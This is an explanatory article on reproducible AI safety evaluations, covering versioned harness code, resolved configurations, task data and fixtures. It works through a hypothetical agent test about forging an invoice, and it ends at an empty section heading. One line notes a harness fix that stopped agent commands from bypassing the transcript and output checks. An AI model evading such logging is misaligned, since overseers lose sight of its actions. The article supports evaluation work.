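# Reproducible safety evaluation of AI systems: versioned code, configuration and data, and the removal of undocumented manual steps

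## What an evaluation run consists of and what it means to reproduce one

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, or tends to do it when asked. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, the test is usually a set of tasks. Software sends each task to the model, stores the response and scores it. An evaluation is reproducible if another person can rerun it from the materials the first evaluator left and get a result that agrees with the first. Publishing the tasks is not enough, because the score also depends on the test software, its settings, the machines, the grading method and decisions people make along the way.

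NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, described consistent practices for the validity, transparency and reproducibility of AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". Yet developers already use evaluations to assess risk before release. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to a full assessment of large-scale risks, including model evaluations, before they put a model on the market, according to the *Safety & Security Chapter* on the Future of Life Institute's website. If a developer releases a model because an evaluation found a low rate of harmful behaviour, and nobody can reproduce that rate, nobody can tell whether the model is safe or the grading program was broken during that run.

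If a developer measures 23% harmful behaviour in one model and 15% in its successor a year later, but someone rewrote the test program in between, the drop might come from the new model or the new program. Comparisons between models can have legal consequences because, under the EU chapter, a developer need not publish a summary report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

Outside reviewers depend on reproducibility most directly, since they did not see the original run. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that many headline results cannot be rerun because the developers never made the models publicly usable. Llama's developers, for instance, had to copy scores for the rival models PaLM and Chinchilla from technical reports.

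### One task, from prompt to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools) carries out harmful requests. She writes 200 tasks in which the agent has simulated email and banking tools. In task 117, the agent has access to a roofing firm's mailbox. The user asks it to find an unpaid invoice, replace the firm's account number with the user's own, resend the invoice to the customer, and then transfer the customer's payment to a second account.

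The harness, the program that runs the test, reads this task from a data file. It starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for the agent to act in, from a container image. The image packages an operating system and software so that anyone can start identical machines. The harness then loads the fixtures, the fixed parts of the test world, into the sandbox. In this test they are a mock mailbox with 60 messages and a mock bank database with known balances. Next, the harness sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The harness's settings, together called the configuration, include the wording of the general instructions, the limit of 30 steps, and the temperature, a number that controls how randomly the model chooses each next word.

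The model responds with a call to the search tool. A scaffold runs the search on the mock mailbox and returns the result. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The loop continues until the model declines, reports that it has finished or reaches the limit. In this run, the agent finds the invoice, changes the account number, sends the message and stops without moving any money. The harness stores the full sequence of prompts, outputs and tool calls as a transcript.

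A grader is anything that turns output into a score. One grader here, a small program, inspects the bank database, finds no transfer and marks the task as safe. The other, a second language model, reads the transcript and marks the task as harmful because the forged invoice went out. Since the two marks differ, the evaluator reads the transcript herself and marks the task as harmful. Her decision is a manual step, meaning an action by a person, outside the code, that affects the result. She had already taken other manual steps when she tried three versions of the general instructions and kept one, and when she restarted four tasks after the mock mail server hung. Finally, she counts 46 harmful outcomes in 200 tasks, or 23%.

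That one execution of the test, from the first prompt to the final score, is an evaluation run. Its result is a function of seven inputs and of chance:

S = f(M, H, C, D, E, G, P, ε)

| Input | In the example | Can the evaluator fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| M, model | one snapshot, a fixed version of the model's weights | yes, if she holds the weights; with a model on a provider's servers she can often only record its name, the provider and the date |
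| H, harness | the test program, with the scaffold | yes, by naming the exact version of the code |
| C, configuration | instructions, temperature, 30-step limit | yes |
| D, data and fixtures | 200 tasks, mailbox, bank database | yes |
| E, environment | container image, sandbox, hardware | the software yes, the hardware often only on record |
| G, graders | checking program, grading model and its prompt | the program yes; the grading model as for M |
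| P, human decisions | choice of instructions, four restarts, the verdict on task 117 | no, unless a written rule or code replaces them; otherwise she can record them |
| ε, chance | random choice of words, timing | only in part; repeated runs show its size |

Reproducibility means that the evaluator has either fixed or recorded every one of the seven. The reason shows when a second run gives a different score. Write x for the inputs of the first run and x′ for those of the second. The difference between the scores then splits into two parts:

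S′ − S = [f(x′, ε′) − f(x, ε′)] + [f(x, ε′) − f(x, ε)]

The left bracket is the effect of changed inputs, and the right bracket is the effect of chance. If all inputs stayed fixed, the left bracket is zero and any difference is due to chance. If an input changed and both evaluators recorded it, the second evaluator can identify the change and may be able to restore the old version. If an input was neither fixed nor recorded, she cannot tell how much of the difference comes from changed inputs and how much from chance.

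Published results have this problem too. *AgentS4D* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that work in office-like software environments, has 328 cases and closely resembles the invented test. It ran GPT-5.5 in two scaffolds, which the paper calls harnesses. Attacks succeeded in 212 cases with Hermes and 218 with Claude Code. Each case ran once per combination of model and scaffold, so a reader cannot tell how much of the six-case difference is due to the scaffold and how much to chance. In Hermes, attacks succeeded in 48 more cases against Gemini 3.1 Pro than against GPT-5.5, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

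Official guidance covers most of the table. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government bodies for AI measurement, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact code version, all relevant settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. It also advises them to keep the logs of both the tested model and any grading model. For human decisions, it asks evaluators who adjust a test step by step to record each change, the reason for it and its effect. However, its scope excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the 200-task test is both. It lists scaffold design and sandbox configuration among the additional problems that agents bring. *AgentS4D* fills part of this gap by asking anyone who reports a reproduction to name the exact version of each component, from the cases and the container to the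 harness, its adapter, the analysis scripts and the archived results.

### What the three words mean

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers with checkable results, uses three words for getting a result again. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines them by who does the work and with what materials:

- Repeatability: researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. The evaluator runs her 200 tasks again next week.
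- Reproducibility: an independent group obtains the same result with the original author's artifacts, meaning the code, data and other digital objects of the study. A colleague at another institute runs her package.
- Replicability: an independent group obtains the same result with artifacts that it developed entirely by itself. A third team writes its own harness, mailbox and graders.

Other bodies have used these words differently, and ACM itself swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020, on the advice of a standards organisation (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A badge from before mid-May 2020 may therefore carry the opposite meaning. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) had traced ACM's earlier choice to a vocabulary for physical measurement that does not define "replicability". The literature has still not settled on one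 usage. *Reproducible Workflow* (2020) sorted published usage into four groups, two of which give the words opposite meanings.

A smaller difference remains after the swap. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the US National Academies reserve "replicability" for studies that collect new data by similar methods. A team that wrote a new harness for the same 200 tasks would fall between the two definitions, because it would be using new code with existing task data. Reproducibility is the most important of these terms for safety work, and its definitions have converged. The EU chapter defines it as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, techniques, code and evaluation conditions, which is close to ACM's current definition.

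### Recomputing, rerunning and rebuilding

Reproducing an evaluation can mean different amounts of work. The simplest form is to recompute the scores from stored transcripts, without running the model again, so the second evaluator needs no access to it. For example, every number in *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), a study of how settings change leaderboard scores, can be recomputed from 48 published record files and one random seed in about ten seconds on an ordinary processor. The paper separately lists the configurations and analysis steps for readers who want to rebuild its results from the original benchmarks.

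How much someone can learn by recomputing results depends on what the first evaluator kept. Those record files list whether the answer to each question was correct under each configuration, so a reader can check the arithmetic but hardly the grading. Full transcripts are therefore more useful than scores, because a second person could reopen task 117 and disagree about the forged invoice.

Rerunning the package means querying the model again. *AgentS4D* describes four steps. First, the evaluator checks the case's description and files. Second, she starts the recorded software image, connects the model, sets up the services the case needs, and runs the case in a fresh container. Third, she exports the resulting files and service logs and applies the checking program. Fourth, scripts compute the tables. These steps require a working package, but *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found that only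 39% of the safety-benchmark papers it examined offered code that ran without changes.

Categories of reproduction borrowed from other fields can mislead when applied to model evaluations. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), on social science, distinguishes running the original authors' code on identical data from reproducing their results using only the paper's description and the same data. In social science, the data already exist when the code runs, whereas in a model evaluation the transcripts are the data, and a rerun produces new ones. Running the original analysis code on identical data therefore corresponds to recomputing results from existing transcripts, which doesn't show that the model would behave the same way again.

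Rebuilding the test from its written description is the hardest of the three. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used harness, argue that a publication's description alone is likely to leave some details of an evaluation unspecified. Their main example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. An earlier comparison found that three independent implementations of it produced widely different scores and even ranked the models differently. The seemingly trivial choice between averaging over all questions and averaging over the 57 subjects shifts the result by several percentage points, and reports often don't state which was used.

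Agent tests need more description than non-agent tests, but their descriptions seem to be less complete. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored twelve such papers on five kinds of information about how the evaluation ran. The mean was 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for older, non-agent benchmarks. None of the twelve fully specified its harness, mainly because the papers cited labels in a repository whose contents can change later. This is a small pilot audit, and it acknowledges that its scoring scheme may not be the right one, but it is plausible that agent benchmarks disclose less. For example, "The agent receives harmful requests and has email and banking tools" is a fair summary of the 200-task test, but it leaves open whether a forged invoice without a transfer counts.

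### Identical results and agreeing results

Only recomputation with a fixed program should be expected to reproduce a result digit for digit. If the result differs, something is wrong with the files or the code. In a rerun, setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness in word choice, but NAAIMES warns that outputs still vary, for example because the provider's machines process requests in batches. In an agent test, a small variation can grow. A differently worded search returns different messages, which changes the rest of the transcript.

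Reruns are therefore judged by statistical agreement, meaning that the second score should differ from the first by no more than chance would explain. If the colleague's rerun of the 200 tasks finds 51 harmful outcomes where the first found 46, the two runs may well agree, even though nearly every transcript will differ in wording. The size of the gap that chance can explain can be calculated, and it depends on the number of tasks and of repeated runs. ACM's definitions allow for such a gap by requiring a result "with stated precision". According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers who award reproduction badges at computer-systems conferences also allow a tolerance and check for consistency with the paper's main claims.

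A single run does not show how wide the tolerance should be. Biderman and colleagues reprint two charts of the same models on GPQA, a set of science questions. One chart shows scores from a single run and the other shows 95% intervals from ten runs, and they lead to very different conclusions about which model is better. If an evaluator publishes only a single score of 46, someone who repeats the evaluation and gets 51 can't tell whether they have reproduced the result.

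### Reproducible and wrong

Agreement between runs is not evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The EU chapter therefore requires internal and external validity as well as reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate and free of methodological faults within the test setting. External validity means that the results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside that setting.

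Biderman and colleagues tested the older model GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice school science questions, with two common prompt formats. It scored 72.4% with one and 26.5% with the other, each with a margin of about 1.8 points. Anyone who reruns the second version should get roughly 26.5% again, which is about what guessing would give. The researchers concluded from the model's answers that it was failing to follow the format, so the low score is reproducible but a poor measure of scientific knowledge. In a safety test, the same fault would make a model look safe. An agent that cannot write its tool calls in the format the scaffold requires will never send the forged invoice, and it will score 0 harmful outcomes out of 200 in every rerun.

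## Versioning the evaluation code and its configuration

The harness and its configuration are the easiest of the seven inputs to hold constant, because both are text and the evaluator usually has all of it. They also change often. A bug fix, a reworded instruction or a newer library can change the score even when the test's name stays the same.

### Fixing the code before a run

Most programmers keep code in Git, a version-control system that stores every saved state of a set of files. Git identifies each saved state, called a commit, by a content hash, a short string computed from the contents. Anyone with the hash and access to the repository can fetch exactly those files. A branch or release name is a weaker reference because the repository's owner can later point it at different files.

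If an evaluator edits the grading prompt and starts a run without committing the edit, the commit in her records won't match the code she ran. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores the commit hash with every run. According to UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.log*, it also stores a "dirty" flag, which marks uncommitted changes or untracked files. A later reader can see from the flag that something was uncommitted, but can't recover the missing edit. It is safer for the launch script to refuse to start if anything in the folder is uncommitted. Quick trial runs can skip this check, as long as nobody publishes a score from one.

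Even careful organisations don't always link a score to the exact code that produced it. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, publishes the definitions of several of its tasks and describes them as "extremely close" to the code it used. It plans to tie each run to an exact Git revision. Until then, an outsider who gets a different score can't rule out the small remaining difference in code as the cause.

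The evaluator's own code is only a small part of what runs, because the harness loads libraries that load further libraries. If a project specifies "version 3 or later" of a library, the installer will typically pick the newest one available that day. A lock file prevents this by listing the exact version of every library, including those loaded by other libraries. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect include an example of the problem, a fix for a type of streamed model response that failed with version 3.31 or later of OpenAI's Python library. Before that fix, the same version of Inspect could have worked for one person and failed for another, depending on when they installed it. The notes also list a fix that stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript and the output checks. A fix like that could change a safety score, since a grader who works from the transcript can't mark an action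 that is missing from it.

### Version numbers for tasks

If two runs used different commits, a reader knows that the code changed but not whether the change affects the score. Someone has to judge that, and can publish the judgement by giving each task a version number.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, gives each task a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-D. Its *Task Versioning* policy requires maintainers to raise the number whenever a change could make a model's new results incomparable with its old ones. This covers changes to the prompt, data, scoring logic or influential parameters, and bug fixes that affect results. The letter tracks the task's interface. Renaming a parameter makes old commands fail, so 3-D becomes 3-E, while rewriting the prompt changes 3-D to 4-D. Inspect stores only the number as the task version, and two runs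 with the same number are supposed to be comparable.

Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to run an old version of a task. Its example is MLE-Bench, a test in which agents enter machine-learning competitions. Version 4-B, from February 2026, raised the time limit per sample to six minutes. To run the earlier 3-A, the evaluator searches the commit history for the commit that introduced 4-B, installs the package from the commit before it, and checks that the task's version is 3-A. GPT-4o won a medal in 18.2% of competitions under 3-A and in 31.8% under 4-B.

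Inspect Evals presents the longer time limit as the expected reason for the higher scores, but also warns that differences within the standard error are probably noise. That warning deserves more weight here, because the percentages correspond to 4 and 7 medals in 22 competitions, with standard errors of 8.2 and 9.9 points. If the two runs are treated as independent, the gap of 13.6 points is about one standard error of the difference, so the time limit may have had little or no effect. Raising the version number was still right, because nobody could have known in advance whether the new limit would affect scores. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* justifies the policy on the grounds that people who ignore versions may credit the model with a change that came from the test.

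The system depends on maintainers noticing which changes matter. A sample changelog entry in Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* describes a fix to how StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, chooses its grading model in some cases. A different grading model can change a large share of the scores, even though the fix looks minor. An evaluator should therefore record the commit as well as the task version.

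In lm-evaluation-harness, maintained by Biderman and colleagues, each task has a settings file with the prompt template, the rule for extracting answers, the metric and a version number. The harness prints the version next to the score and saves the task's settings with the results.

### Prompts, answer extraction and scaffolds

The prompt template is the text into which the harness inserts each question. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. All four use the same questions and answer options but differ in almost everything else.

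| Library | Default temperature | How the model should answer | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 for models reached over an API | think step by step; no fixed format | none |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | think step by step; last line "Answer:" and a letter | depends on the model; none for reasoning models |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | give the final answer as A, B, C or D | none |
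| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | last line "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." |

Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size when it repeated a single implementation. For a score of 77% on 198 questions, the standard error of one run is about 3 points, so the test is too small to distinguish an effect of a few points from no effect.

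Epoch AI thinks prompts now matter little for reasoning models on simple tests. They mattered more for older models, as the two prompt formats on ARC-Easy showed, and Epoch AI expects them to matter more in agent tests.

Answer extraction is the step in which a program finds the answer in the model's text. Implementations of GPQA-Diamond typically search for a fixed pattern. If the pattern is "Answer:" followed by a letter, a model that writes "so the correct option is C" gets no credit for a correct answer. In a safety test, extraction errors can raise or lower the measured rate. If the grading model in the 200-task test writes its verdict in a sentence, and one line of the harness searches that sentence for the word "harmful", the harness will count "not harmful" as a harmful outcome and inflate the rate in every rerun.

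Scaffolds have larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. The scaffold determines the agent's tools, prompts and sampling settings, so switching it changes many things at once. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in setting up this kind of test.

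Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the best systems can do. Tailoring the scaffold to each model makes comparison difficult and risks tuning the scaffold to the test. For safety evaluations, I think the right scaffold depends on the claim being made. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous needs a strong scaffold, because a weak one could hide the ability. To show that harmful behaviour fell from one model to another, the developer needs to use the same scaffold for both.

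Developers don't always keep the set-up constant when they run the same benchmark on successive models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified across several releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 489 of the 500 problems with three tools, one of them for planning. For Claude 4, Anthropic used all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning on again for Opus 4.6 and averaged the score over 25 trials, then went back to 5 trials for Mythos and Opus 4.7. Each choice may have been sensible at the time, but differences between the published scores reflect changes in the set-up as well as changes in the models.

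### One model in two harnesses

A clear recent case involves ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

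OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, summarising a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so readers can't tell how much of the 25-point gain came from each setting. The harness also measured the conversation limit in tokens, the units in which a model processes text, instead of characters, but OpenAI considers the two nearly equivalent for this benchmark.

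OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, later found the same kind of effect. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's results for a newer model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

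| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. When the effort level is the same, the gap is 35.9 points at "max" and 45.1 at "high".

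The table also shows that settings interact. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by about 3 points in the Provider Adapter harness. If a report omits the reasoning effort, readers can't correct for it with a typical value, because the effect depends on the harness. More effort doesn't always raise the score either. In the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort.

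In ARC Prize's view, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

When a score is repeated without its harness label, readers can no longer tell which harness produced it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the score as 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so the like-for-like gain was 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

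Smaller choices, such as which programming interface the harness uses to call a model, can also affect results. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's claim that its newer interface improves results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax, another developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. Both companies would like evaluators to use their interfaces, so independent checks of these figures would be useful.

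### The analysis that produces the headline figure

Code can change a published result after the last task has finished. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, publishes a figure called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The calculation starts from roughly 230 tasks that each model attempts several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. A program then fits a curve to the results:

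p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, and h is the time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The program searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program instead multiplied the measure of fit by a constant C, set to 10, and subtracted β². This penalty, a form of regularisation, favoured small values of β, which made every curve too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The test suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there is little data at that end to constrain the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting the mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR made the correction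 by changing only C, to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

No model had to be rerun, because the passes and failures did not change. If an outsider had repeated all of METR's runs in February with identical results, then analysed them with the March version of the program, her horizon for a recent model could have been a fifth shorter than the published one. She might have searched for the cause in the model or the scaffold. The mistake also made progress look somewhat faster than the data implied, because it tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones.

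Others could copy how METR handled the correction. Its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the correction with its date and links to the analysis code and raw data, so anyone can recompute the figures. The page also labels results by test suite version. The current version is 1.1, which METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) when the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks.

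Other defensible choices in the analysis have effects as large as the mistake did. When METR counted all results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change can only improve a model's results. A few failures on very easy tasks had kept the standard curve shallow, and without them the fitted curve was steeper. Using different curve shapes lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 by 40%, to just over 7 hours.

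METR finds that reasonable alternative analyses mostly stay within its confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction. It considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. This seems right, so the 20% correction shouldn't much change anyone's view of a single model. The correction is still a good reason to give the analysis program its own commit and name that commit beside the headline figure.

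Even a simple percentage depends on analysis code. The 200-task test has two graders, and they disagree on some tasks. Suppose the checking program marks 29 tasks as harmful and the grading model marks 47. In Inspect, a task's author can declare the headline metric; otherwise, Inspect uses the first metric of the first score. Someone who swaps the two graders while tidying the code could then move the headline rate from 14.5% to 23.5% without changing any marks.

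### How a run gets its settings

The evaluator rarely types every setting. Most values come from defaults, and several places can override them. UK AISI's *Task Configuration* gives the order for Inspect, in which each later source overrides the earlier ones:

1. the task definition
2. changes that a program makes to the task before the run
3. a file called ".env"
4. environment variables, which are settings stored in the user's session
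5. options on the command line, or passed directly when a program starts the run

If the task definition sets the temperature to 0.5, the ".env" file sets it to 0.0 and the command line doesn't set it, the model runs at 0.0.

The ".env" file is the most likely source of trouble. Inspect looks for it in the current folder and, if there is none, in the folders above, so a file left over from another project can change a run. Such files often contain secret access keys, so people usually keep them out of version control. UK AISI says it is often good practice to commit an example file that lists the names of the variables but not their values. Because the values are not in the commit, two people can run the same command from the same commit with different settings.

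Programs that adjust settings can also go wrong. Inspect's function for modifying a task changes the original instead of making a copy. UK AISI warns that if someone loads a task once and uses the function to make two variants with different agents, both variants end up with the second agent. An evaluator who made this mistake would run one scaffold twice while believing she was comparing two, and she might report that the scaffold makes no difference.

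An evaluator needs more than the file she wrote as a record. She needs the resolved configuration, which lists every value the run used, including defaults. Inspect stores all of a task's arguments with their defaults, and separately stores those the user set explicitly. The command described in UK AISI's *inspect log* exports a past run's configuration to a file, and Inspect can start a new run from that file. Inspect Flow, a tool for running batches of Inspect tests, has a preview mode that prints the resolved configuration before a run, as Meridian Labs' *Running Flows* explains. Users can also specify the Python version and libraries in the Inspect Flow configuration, but these fields take effect only in an isolated environment, which the user has to choose.

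Inspect lets an operator change some limits during a run, so saving the values at the start is not always enough. Inspect records who made the change, when and why, and can compute the settings in force at the end.

A content hash makes resolved configurations easy to compare. The harness removes passwords and irrelevant items such as the output folder, sorts the remaining fields, writes them in a fixed format, and computes the hash, which the evaluator publishes next to the score. If a colleague's hash matches, the recorded settings are the same. Both people need to keep the full files, because the hash can't show which settings differ. Hashing only the file that the evaluator wrote would miss the most important differences, because that file stays the same when a default changes.

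Some settings are determined outside the harness. Epoch AI runs its benchmarks at each model's default API temperature, which the provider sets and could change. The configuration should therefore either set a temperature or record that the run used the provider's default, with the date. A setting can also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found one route to gpt-oss on which all three levels of reasoning effort gave the same performance.

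### The 200-task test as a configuration file

The resolved configuration of the example could look like this. The comments show where each value came from.

```yaml
commit: 4e1b09c                          # added at launch
uncommitted_changes: false               # added at launch
task: office_agent_harm                  # evaluator's file
task_version: 3-A                        # task definition
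model: example-model-2026-02-10          # command line
grader_model: example-grader-2026-01-15  # evaluator's file
system_prompt: instructions_3.txt        # evaluator's file
temperature: 1.0                         # evaluator's file
reasoning_effort: high                   # evaluator's file
max_steps: 30                            # evaluator's file
max_tokens_per_reply: 8192               # harness default
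time_limit_seconds: 600                  # harness default
attempts_per_task: 1                     # harness default
retries_after_error: 0                   # harness default
keep_reasoning_between_steps: true       # scaffold default
provider_safeguards: enabled             # provider default
```

The system prompt holds the general instructions. The evaluator tried three versions, so the file name matters, and the commit preserves the exact wording.

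Limits need precise units. "30 steps" could mean 30 replies from the model or 30 messages in total. If every reply contains one tool call and every call returns a result, 30 messages allow only about 15 actions. Inspect has separate limits for messages and for the model's turns, and its token limit can count all tokens or only output. Inspect also distinguishes total time from working time, which excludes most waiting. Limits that are too tight distort scores. They can lower capability scores, because an answer that gets cut off usually counts as wrong, and raise safety scores, because an agent that runs out of tokens before it does anything harmful counts as safe. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond.

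Retry rules can also change a model's score. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried each failed request up to three times, then scored it as a wrong answer if it still failed. For its public benchmark results, it normally retries until no errors remain. Both rules are reasonable for their purpose, but under the first, a safety test would count a crashed task as harmless unless it had a separate category for errors. In the example, the retry setting is 0, so the evaluator had to restart four tasks by hand.

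The reported rate depends on both the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining their results. Suppose she ran every task five times. If she averaged the results, she would again expect a rate of about 23%. If she counted a task as harmful when *any* of the five attempts was harmful, the expected rate could be anywhere from 23%, if each task always ended the same way, to 73% (1 − 0.77⁵), if every attempt at every task had an independent 23% chance of harm. Even the number of attempts can be unclear. One of METR's pages gives six runs per task, and another gives eight as typical.

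The last line of the file records whether the provider's safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, were on. The score applies to the product that customers use if the safeguards were on, and to the underlying model if they were off. A low score with safeguards on is weak evidence of what would happen if someone got around the filters.

Now suppose the evaluator had saved only the configuration file she wrote herself. It doesn't include her time limit of 600 seconds, because that was a default. A colleague uses the same commit, lock file, model and saved settings, but a forgotten ".env" file in a parent folder sets the limit to 180 seconds. The agent runs out of time in 31 tasks, including 18 that ended in harm in the first run. This time the agent is still reading the mailbox when the run stops, so the graders find nothing harmful.

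If every other task ends as before, the colleague counts 28 harmful outcomes instead of 46, and the rate falls from 23% to 14%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so she may conclude that the provider has changed the model. If both had saved their resolved configurations, comparing the two files would have shown that only the time limit differed.

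## Versioning test data, fixtures and the execution environment

Two people can use the same commit and the same resolved configuration and still give the agent different tests. The task files, the mock mailbox and bank, and the machine they run on can all be outside the code repository, where someone can change them without changing the commit.

### Versions for test data

Small datasets can be stored in the same Git repository as the code. Larger ones are usually on a download server, where the owner can replace a file without renaming it. The evaluator can detect this by recording a content hash of every data file. Before each run, the harness recomputes the hashes and stops if one doesn't match.

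Maintainers publish numbered releases with a changelog that explains each change, and anyone who reports a score should include the release number.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how much a benchmark can change between versions. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. This version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

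Removing problems can change a model's score even if none of its answers change. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43 when Epoch AI removed seven. A model that had solved 20 of the original 50, and none of the seven removed, would rise from 40% to 46.5%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the correction raised all scores and left rankings broadly similar. Comparisons within version 1 therefore mostly held up. Comparing an old model's version 1 score with a new model's version 2 score would overstate progress, so Epoch AI also published version 2 scores for a selection of notable models. Epoch AI still links to version 1.

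If maintainers only remove a task or fix a reference answer, evaluators can recompute old scores from stored transcripts, but they have to run the models again if a task is reworded. Suppose the evaluator of the 200-task test finds that task 42, which she had counted as harmful, describes an ordinary refund. She can remove it, recompute the rate as 45 out of 199, or 22.6%, and report that figure for version 1.1 of her data.

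OpenAI's two audits of coding benchmarks suggest that such errors are common. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole set. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the other 362 may contain more.

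OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents and a researcher classed 200 of them as broken, and a separate review by engineers classed 249 that way. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

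The best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, so models must be passing some of the broken ones. This can happen because some tests are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, or because a model that has seen the original fix can satisfy an unreasonably strict test. A flawed dataset can therefore raise or lower a score, and readers can't correct for the flaws by adding a fixed amount.

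### Loading, resetting and checking fixtures

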